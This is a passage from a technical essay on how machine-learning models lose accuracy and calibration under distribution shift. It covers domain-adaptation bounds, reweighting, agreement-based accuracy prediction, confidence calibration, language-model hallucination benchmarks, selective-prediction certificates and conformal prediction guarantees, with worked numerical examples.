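WILDS was an early attempt to measure such losses across many applications. It contains ten datasets, with shifts between hospitals, wildlife cameras, regions, groups of people and other sources. Models trained in the usual way did substantially worse on the shifted data in all ten, and the training methods then available for shifts did not close the gap. But Koh and colleagues had chosen datasets with large losses and set aside others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places, because the shift made little difference. WILDS therefore shows that natural shifts can substantially reduce performance, but not how often they do.

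Newer kinds of model show similar losses. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers nine models pre-trained on large numbers of tables, and all nine lost accuracy under each of three shifts. Models pre-trained on real tables lost about as much accuracy as those pre-trained on artificial ones, and were more accurate after the shift only because they had been more accurate before it. In *OODBench* (2026), every vision-language model did significantly worse on the hard shifted images than on familiar ones. *OODBench* selects the shifted images using other models' scores, so the selection probably accounts for some of that drop.

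Detectors of AI-written text show how a summary score can hide the loss. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one benchmark and tested on several had AUROCs ranging from 0.995 down to 0.605. On one benchmark the AUROC was still high, at 0.92. But with the threshold set to flag only 1% of human texts by mistake, as a university might choose to limit false accusations, the detector caught just 4% of the machine-written texts in that benchmark.

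### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Measuring these losses required labels, the correct answers for the new data. Labels are often expensive or slow to obtain, whereas new inputs are available as soon as the system is in use, so it would be useful to predict the loss from the inputs alone.

Without further assumptions, nobody can. Suppose that a program learned to read dates on forms from a country where people write the month first. It now processes forms on which only two dates occur, equally often, and the forms may come from either of two countries:

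| Date on the form | Share of forms | Program's reading | Right answer, month-first country | Right answer, day-first country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04 | 50% | 4 March | 4 March | 3 April |
| 04/03 | 50% | 3 April | 3 April | 4 March |
| **Error rate** | | | **0%** | **100%** |

The inputs and the program's answers are identical in both countries. Any method that estimates the error rate from these alone must give the same estimate for both, however many forms it uses, and that estimate will be off by at least 50 percentage points for at least one country.

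Real forms would soon include a date like 25/12, which shows that the day comes first. But using that date to interpret the others assumes that people in one country all use the same order. Every method for predicting accuracy without labels needs some assumption about how inputs relate to answers, and its guarantee may fail if that assumption is false.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out what such a guarantee has to contain. For a classifier h chosen from a class H of possible classifiers, their bound is

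e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + D + λ

The first term, e_old(h), is the error rate on the old distribution, which testers can measure with labelled data.

D is a distance between the distributions of old and new inputs. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the probability that the two disagree on an old input and the probability that they disagree on a new one. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of the HΔH-divergence.) D requires no labels. It never exceeds the total variation distance between the two distributions, because that distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, including disagreements between classifiers.

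The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one classifier in H does well on both distributions.

The proof uses h*, the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a new case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so e_new(h) is at most e_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs. That rate is at most D higher than on old inputs. They can disagree on an old input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on old inputs is at most e_old(h) + e_old(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

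The expense-claim example, in which a new limit changes the right decision for a tenth of claims, shows why λ matters. If the program made no errors under the old rule, the first term is zero. The claims themselves haven't changed, so D is also zero. But every classifier must be wrong about that tenth under one rule or the other, so λ is 0.10, which equals the program's new error rate. Calculating λ requires knowing the right decisions under the new rule. People often assume instead that λ is small, which means assuming there is little concept shift.

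Even where λ is negligible, the bound is of little use for very low failure rates. Its terms are added together, so a limit of one failure in 10,000 requires D to be below one in 10,000 too. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) add in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that bounds of this type become looser as the shift grows and don't match observed trends.

### Reweighting the old test data

A stronger assumption allows an actual estimate. Under covariate shift, the model's probability of being wrong on input x, written e(x), stays the same, and only the frequency of x changes. Multiplying and dividing by the old frequency gives

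e_new = Σₓ P_new(x) e(x) = Σₓ P_old(x) w(x) e(x), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old distribution, from which testers have labelled data. They weight each old test case by w(x), known as the density ratio, and average the weighted errors. System B's subgroup grows from 1% to 20% of cases, so each case in the subgroup gets a weight of 20 and every other case gets 0.81. B fails on the whole subgroup, so the estimate is 1% × 20 = 20%, which is correct.

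The formula also guarantees that if no weight is larger than W, the failure probability can rise at most W-fold. Suppose a system has passed 30,000 tests without a failure, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. After a shift like B's, the same tests show only that it fails less than once in 500 uses, because just 300 of them concerned the subgroup that now matters most.

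Reweighting fails completely if the new data include inputs that never occurred in the old data. P_old(x) is then zero, the ratio is infinite, and there are no test cases to reweight. Waymo's miles in Phoenix, for example, cannot be reweighted to estimate performance in a snowstorm. If such inputs were rare in the old data rather than absent, a few cases with huge weights can largely determine the estimate.

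Testers usually have to estimate the weights, which adds further error. One way is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives input x a probability c(x) of being new, the weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)), multiplied by the ratio of old to new sample sizes. With images or text, this classifier often separates the two samples almost perfectly by some irrelevant detail, such as the camera's colour balance, and most weights are then close to zero.

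If the correct answers for the same inputs have changed, an estimate of the model's performance can be wrong by any amount, and the inputs alone won't reveal the error. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume a fixed relation between inputs and answers. It studies the harder case in which the population changes while faults also appear in the data.

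### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Another approach uses the relationship between models' accuracy before and after a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models under the same shift and found that, when accuracy on the new data was plotted against accuracy on the old data, the models often lay almost on a straight line. This held for several collections of everyday images and for the satellite images in WILDS, across different model designs and amounts of training data. The tabular models tested in 2026 also follow the pattern. Models that are more accurate before the shift therefore tend to remain more accurate after it, although they can still lose accuracy.

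Finding the line takes labels from the new data, which is what operators lack. Baek and colleagues discovered a way around this for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels, and plotted agreement on new data against agreement on old data. Whenever accuracy lay on a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. (Both lines are straight after a standard transformation, the probit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.)

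For the satellite images, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163, and the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. Based on the accuracy line, a network with 60% accuracy on old images would have 53% on new ones. An operator without labels could use the agreement line and predict 55%. Where the pattern held, the method's average error was at most two percentage points.

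The pattern was much weaker on the WILDS tumour slides, where old accuracy accounted for only 26% of the variation in new accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the satellite images. Agreement was also scattered, so an operator could have seen that the method was unsafe there. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can reverse. If some training labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which can raise its accuracy on old data and lower it on new data.

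*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering ten methods for predicting accuracy, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 models. The methods use signals such as a model's confidence, the spread of its predictions and its agreement with other models. Yu and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the models, on a scale where a correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, and counted anything above 0.7 as effective. No method was effective on every dataset. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29. Its correlation was 0.99 on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, but −0.64 on the tumour slides and −0.53 on a set of chest X-rays, where it tended to rank worse models above better ones.

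The failures were worst where a shortcut had stopped working. In the training data from a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people are women, so models learn to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. Networks that share a shortcut make the same mistakes and so agree with one another. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. The methods worked much better when Yu and colleagues formed subgroups that did not involve a shortcut.

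The date forms show why the pattern cannot support a guarantee. Programs trained on month-first dates would agree with one another exactly as often in the day-first country, since the forms are the same. Their agreement would lie perfectly on a line that predicted no loss, while a program that had been perfect would now get every date wrong. Researchers have found the linear pattern in the shifts they have studied, but nothing ensures that the next shift will follow it. The predictions are also far too imprecise for a strict reliability claim. With an average error of two points, an operator could use them to notice that accuracy may have dropped from 90% to 70%, but not to distinguish one failure in 100 from one in 10,000.

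Labeling a modest number of cases from the new environment can bound the model's error rate there, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If an operator draws 300 of these cases at random and the model gets all of them right, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to check the sepsis model on their own patients before relying on it.

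## Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Labelling 300 new cases can bound a model's error rate, but it doesn't show which future answers will be wrong. Most models can attach a confidence to each answer, such as 92% for "pneumonia". If these figures were accurate, an operator could act on the confident answers and pass the rest to a person.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort labelled test answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

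ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. With 1,000 answers in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 65% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 75% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 95% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| **ECE** | | | | **0.085** |

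This model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. Opposite errors cancel only when they fall in the same bin, so the ECE depends on where testers draw the boundaries. If they put all 1,000 answers in one bin, the ECE would be only 0.045, because average confidence is 81% and average accuracy is 76.5%.

ECE is also a weak test of very high confidence. An answer given with 99.99% confidence may fall in the same bin as one given with 91%, although the first figure implies only one error in 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming an error rate that low would take about 30,000 error-free answers at that confidence.

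### Calibrated but useless

Suppose systems C and D are both right 90% of the time. C reports 90% confidence for every answer. D reports 99% for four fifths of its answers and 54% for the rest, and is right exactly that often in each group. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If the operator of D passes the uncertain fifth to a person, the error rate among the remaining answers drops from 10% to 1%. The operator of C has no way to choose which answers to pass on.

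C's confidence scores do not rank its answers. Its AUROC, here the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, is 0.5, while D's is 0.90. A system can also rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated. If D reported 100% and 95% instead of 99% and 54%, its ECE would be much worse, but the operator could still identify the riskiest fifth of its answers.

### Temperature scaling and deep ensembles

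In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that neural networks were often overconfident, and that a correction with a single number, called temperature scaling, fixed much of the problem. A network that classifies images computes a score zᵢ for each possible label i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is 1 in an ordinary network. Developers train the network as usual, freeze it, and run it on labelled examples it did not train on. They choose the T that minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. From then on, they divide every score by that T. If two labels have scores of 4 and 1, the first gets a probability of 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2.

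Temperature scaling doesn't change which label has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With only two labels, it also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, so it could not turn system C into system D. A single value of T can't correct overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others. For the model in the table, a higher T would reduce the overconfidence in the top bin but make the lowest bin even more underconfident.

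Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the same year, can also improve the ranking. Developers train several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting points, then average the networks' probabilities for each new input. If three networks give a label 98%, 95% and 20%, the ensemble gives it 71%.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks and makes use of underspecification. Where training did not settle the answer, the networks tend to disagree, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the networks make because of a shared shortcut. An ensemble of five networks also takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

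### Confidence when the data change

Calibration holds for a particular mix of cases. If system B from the first section reported 99% confidence for every case, it would be perfectly calibrated in testing. If the subgroup it always gets wrong then grew to 20% of cases, it would still report 99% confidence but be right only 80% of the time.

Concept shift is worse, because a model computes its confidence from the input alone. A program that reads 03/04 as 4 March with 99% confidence in a month-first country will give the same reading with the same confidence in a day-first country, where it is always wrong.

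In a classic 2019 study, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared temperature scaling, ensembles and several other methods on images, text and advertising data. They corrupted the images in 16 ways, such as adding blur or noise, at five strengths. As the corruption grew stronger, accuracy fell and calibration generally got worse. Good calibration on the original test data did not reliably carry over. Temperature scaling did well on the original images but much worse than ensembles under strong corruption, because developers had chosen T to suit the error rate on the original data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks seemed to be enough, but their calibration also worsened as the shift grew.

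Researchers have since looked for signals that could supplement a network's confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction deserves more trust if it stays the same after six mild changes to the image, including a slight rotation, blur and noise. On unaltered images, in every family of models, this check was worse than the network's highest probability at separating right from wrong predictions. In one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. A mild change can switch the predicted label only if it moves the scores enough to close the gap between the top two. That gap is already part of the network's output, and among predictions with similar gaps, knowing how far the scores moved barely helped identify the wrong ones.

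The check did help when something had distorted the confidence itself. When attackers made tiny changes to the pixels to cause errors, the network tended to be more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones. Low confidence therefore identified attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, while the consistency check reached 0.83. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but with far fewer successful attacks. The check also helped with noisy images, but that gain did not carry over to kinds of shift missing from the training data.

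### Why language models guess

A language model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, so testers can measure its calibration directly. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the expected calibration error on such questions rose from 0.007 after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, to 0.074 after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a calibrated pre-trained model still produces falsehoods. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If raising or lowering all its high probabilities by some factor would reduce the penalty, training tends to make that adjustment, so the model ends up roughly calibrated. But calibration does not supply facts missing from the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern,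 so a model that never saw a person's birthday can only spread its probability over many dates, nearly all wrong.

Their proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of labelling given statements as valid or invalid. Apart from small corrections, the error rate in producing statements is at least about twice the error rate in labelling them. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they also use Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of observations seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the training text.

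Later training could teach a model to answer that way, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine score this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

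p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and answering with 80% confidence loses a point on average. This shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from it.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which models must answer from memory. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

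wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model failed to get fully right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Leading models differ greatly on this measure. The following rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the benchmark's current version. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

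| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model can also have a high rate while giving few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate must be around 57% (12 of every 21 questions it doesn't get right). If it learned the answers to the 9% it now gets neither right nor wrong, it would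 be a better model with just as many wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%.

"Hallucination rate" also has other meanings. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but a copy archived about three hours later listed 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model on the older version of its benchmark, down from 92% for the model before it. OpenAI's own figures also showed an improvement, from 9.4% to 2%, but they are too far from Artificial Analysis's to measure the same quantity.

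Some of the variation between models may come from differences in how likely an answer must be to be right before a model gives it. The instructions don't define "confident", and the net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A hospital would probably want a much higher threshold. Artificial Analysis includes the hallucination rate in its main ranking of models, as Kalai and colleagues advise for prominent rankings, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives that rate half the weight of accuracy.

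### Certifying the answers a system gives

In selective prediction, the operator sets the threshold. The system answers only when a confidence score passes it, and otherwise abstains or hands the case to a person. (Another way to express uncertainty is to give a set of possible answers, as conformal prediction does.)

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how to certify such a system's precision, the share of answered cases that it gets right. The operator first fixes the model, the confidence score and the threshold. Testers then draw a fresh labelled sample, count the answered cases and the errors among them, and calculate the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate. For a target of 90% precision, they certify the system if the bound is at most 10%. They may then try lower thresholds in a fixed order, stopping at the first one that fails and keeping the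 last one that passed. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the guarantee comes from the labelled sample. A threshold is useful as long as the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

An overall certificate can hide a group in which the system does badly, so operators may want one for each type of request or patient. To keep the chance of granting any false certificate below 5%, testers divide that 5% equally among the groups, which makes every test stricter. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered cases each group needs for an 80% chance of certification:

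| Groups | True error rate | Answered cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

A single group with 179 answered cases passes if at most 11 are wrong. Testing fifty groups instead of one requires only 2.5 times as many cases per group, though the total grows from 179 to 22,500. An error rate closer to the limit increases the number of cases needed far more. A system with a 9% error rate still meets the target, but showing this for fifty groups takes about 670,000 answered cases because similar rates are hard to tell apart. RAND needed billions of miles to distinguish two similar death rates for the same reason.

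Merging small groups reduces the amount of data needed, but the merged groups may mean nothing to the people who rely on the certificate. On a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within recognisable categories, such as requests about the same subject. With this restriction, the share of requests that the system could answer under a certificate fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

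The tests also covered four other applications, with one model in each. With a target of 70% precision and a single certificate for all cases, all four models could answer every case. At 90%, a comment-moderation model answered 97% of cases, a skin-lesion classifier 52%, a recommender 32%, and a small language model choosing software tools 17%. With a separate certificate for each of 18 film genres, the recommender answered 4%. Even 90% precision allows one error in ten answers, which is far looser than a limit of one in 10,000.

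### What a shift does to the certificate

The certificate covers only the distribution that produced the labelled sample. Priye and colleagues tested what happens outside that distribution with a set of requests to a digital assistant, including some it had no function for. These out-of-scope requests made up about 6% of the data used for certification. When the researchers raised their share to 30% (a label shift), precision at the old threshold fell to 75%.

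Reweighting the old labelled data by the exact change in shares raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. An operator would normally have to estimate the change, and with estimated weights the system answered 68.7% of requests at 86.7% precision, below the 90% target.

For concept shift, the researchers made some confident correct answers wrong without changing the requests, so reweighting cannot help. With a shift of 5%, certification on newly labelled cases brought precision back to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half the requests. With a shift of 10%, none of the repeated experiments produced a certificate, so the system had to abstain on every request.

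Operators could instead keep the old threshold and monitor the system for changes. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of requests and checked for a change at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of concept shifts of 2.5%. By the time such a monitor raises an alarm, the system has usually given many wrong answers under a certificate that no longer holds.

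## What does conformal prediction guarantee when the data change?

A system that is unsure of an answer can abstain or give a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, makes these sets large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any model and any data distribution, but its guarantee can fail after a shift because it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used to set it up.

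### Split conformal prediction

The most common version keeps some labelled data apart from the training data, for calibration:

1. Developers train the model and freeze it.
2. They choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability the model gives to y. For a model that predicts a number, it can be the distance between the prediction and y.
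3. They compute the score of the right answer for each of n calibration cases.
4. They sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q. Here k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the error target.
5. For each new input, the system returns every answer with a score of at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The system then returns every answer the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a chest X-ray a 70% probability of pneumonia, 20% of heart failure and 10% of a tumour, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. As with selective prediction, the model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated.

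The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Because the model is frozen, the 100 scores are exchangeable too, so if no two are equal, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right answer exactly when that answer's score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This puts it among the lowest 90 of all 100 scores, which has probability 90/100. In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1) without ties and at least that with them. The value k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

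A poor model has the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger. The sets are useless if there are too few calibration cases. When k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so the threshold is infinite and the system returns every possible answer. Avoiding this takes at least 9 calibration cases for a target error rate of 10% and 9,999 for one in 10,000.

### What the guarantee averages over

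The rule of three requires about 30,000 failure-free cases to show an error rate below one in 10,000, three times as many as conformal prediction needs. The difference arises because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, while an operator has only one. With 99 scores, the coverage an operator gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%, and there is a 6% chance that it is below 85%. With 9,999 scores and a target of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is above the target. An operator with 99 scores can have 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% by using the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th.

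The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

Patients would prefer 95% coverage for people exactly like them, but Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this and still give useful intervals. If inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at each input must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because no calibration case matches the new input exactly, and without an assumption of smoothness, the right answers for that input could be completely different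 from those for nearby inputs. A system could meet the requirement with uninformative sets, by returning every possible answer 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would help, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Ordinary conformal prediction with 99.5% coverage meets this requirement, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. The intervals are much wider, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions, because the requirement applies to every possible group that large, including ones nobody has thought of.

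For groups fixed in advance, such as men under 25, developers can calculate a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. If coverage is 90% in every group, overall coverage stays at 90% when the mix of groups changes, provided that the distribution of cases within each group does not change. System B from the first section would need large sets in its subgroup, but its coverage would not fall as the subgroup grew. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that separate thresholds for each possible right answer protect against label shift in the same way, though the sets will be very large unless there are many calibration cases for each answer.

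### Controlling other kinds of error

Coverage counts each case as a hit or a miss. When a model marks a tumour on a scan, it matters how much of the tumour it leaves out. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the average of such a loss. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the system becomes more cautious, for instance by marking more of the scan. Developers choose the least cautious setting λ for which

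(n · R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration cases. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 99 scans and a target of 10%, the model may miss at most 9/99, or 9.1%, of tumour area on average in calibration. If the loss is simply 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the formula allows 9 misses in 99 cases, which leads back to the 90th smallest score.

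Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others proposed in 2021, also works when greater caution doesn't always reduce the loss, and it can limit several kinds of error at once. Developers list candidate settings and use labelled data to test, for each one, the hypothesis that its error is above the limit. They approve a setting only if they can reject that hypothesis. They make the tests strict enough that the chance of approving any setting whose error is above the limit is at most δ. The certificates for selective prediction in the previous section follow this approach.

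Conformal risk control keeps the loss within its limit on average over calibration sets, while Learn-then-Test does so with confidence 1 − δ for the set the developers have. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) compared these two types of guarantee for tumour marking, using CVaR to measure the loss on the worst cases. The limit was 0.2 and the required confidence 80%. Settings chosen for average control exceeded the limit in more than 20% of trials, whereas a method designed for high confidence met the requirement.

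### Reweighting the calibration scores

All of these guarantees depend on calibration cases that resemble the new ones. For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration score by its density ratio w(x), just as testers reweight old test cases. Calibration case i gets the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

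of the total weight, where x is the new input. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to 1 − α. The new case's own share counts as an infinitely high score, because its right answer is unknown.

After system B's shift, cases in the subgroup again get a weight of 20 and all others 0.81. If only one of the 99 calibration cases comes from the subgroup, a new subgroup case has 17% of the total weight. This exceeds the 10% error target, so the threshold is infinite and the system returns every possible answer. With 200 calibration cases, two of them from the subgroup, the new case's share falls to 9% and the threshold is finite again. Reweighting therefore produces an uninformative set rather than a false guarantee when there is too little relevant data.

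Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Coverage with ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% on data like the calibration data, but 82.2% after an artificial covariate shift. With the exact weights, coverage after the shift averaged 90.8%, but it varied more between repetitions because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 calibration cases reweighted for system B's shift carry about as much information as 215 unweighted ones.

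The experimenters knew the exact weights because they had created the shift. With estimated weights, coverage can fall below the target even without a shift. Similar weights can correct for label shift, but correcting for concept shift would take newly labelled cases.

### How much coverage a shift can remove

Suppose all calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another. Without reweighting, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two, because coverage is the probability of an event. The distance must be measured on the joint distributions of inputs and correct answers. If it is 0.05 and the error target is 1%, the guarantee falls from 99% to 94%.

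The loss is added to the error target, so it matters most when the target is strict:

| Error target | Error limit at distance 0.001 | Error limit at distance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 5.01% |

A distance of 0.05 raises the error limit from 10% to 15%, from 1% to 6%, and from 0.01% to about 5%, which is about 500 times the original target. However strict the target, the guaranteed coverage stays below 95% unless the system returns every possible answer. These are worst-case limits, and coverage can rise after a shift if the new cases are easier to predict.

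This argument needs a single old distribution for comparison. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that also covers data that drift throughout the calibration period:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ vᵢ dᵢ

Here vᵢ is the share of the weight that developers give to calibration case i. The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if that case and the new one trade places. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two cases. In the example of a single shift of 0.05, the bound guarantees about 89%, less than the 94% from the direct argument. A stronger form of the bound compares only the scores. If a new camera changes every image but barely changes the model's errors, the distance between the images may be close to 1 while the distance between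 the scores is small.

The bound is also a reason to give recent cases more weight, since they probably resemble the next one most. With a decay of 1% per case, the weights going back in time are 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on. If the distribution changed abruptly 300 cases ago, the older data can then reduce the guarantee by at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points. Unlike estimated density ratios, weights fixed in advance don't reduce the guarantee if there was no shift. But with this decay, the new case's own share of the weight stays above 1% however long the record is, so the threshold is always infinite for an error target of 1% or less.

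Barber and colleagues tested these weights on two and a half years of data about electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes and the weighted version covered 89.0%. The ordinary version's low coverage came mainly from the middle of the period, when transfers were harder to predict. When the researchers shuffled the data, which removes any drift, its coverage rose to 89.9%. A second test used data from American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how votes would change in the rest of the country, as a forecaster might on election night. Ordinary conformal prediction covered only 74.3% of the remaining counties, again with a target of 90%.

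### Adjusting the error target over time

If the right answer becomes known soon after each prediction, an operator can correct the method as it runs. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the fixed error target α with a working value αₜ and updates it after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

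Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises the working value by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run error rate approaches α whatever happens to the data, even if someone picks the cases to cause errors. If αₜ falls below 0, the system returns every possible answer, cannot miss, and αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the system returns an empty set, must miss, and αₜ falls. The working value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it changes by γ(α − errₜ) at each step, these changes can never add up to much, so hits and misses must nearly balance. After T predictions, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

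(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the values above and a starting value of 0.1, this bound is 181/T. After 10,000 predictions, the error rate is guaranteed to be within 1.8 percentage points of 10%, but after 1,000 it could still be as high as 28%. For a 1% target with the same step size, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1.1% takes about 199,000 predictions.
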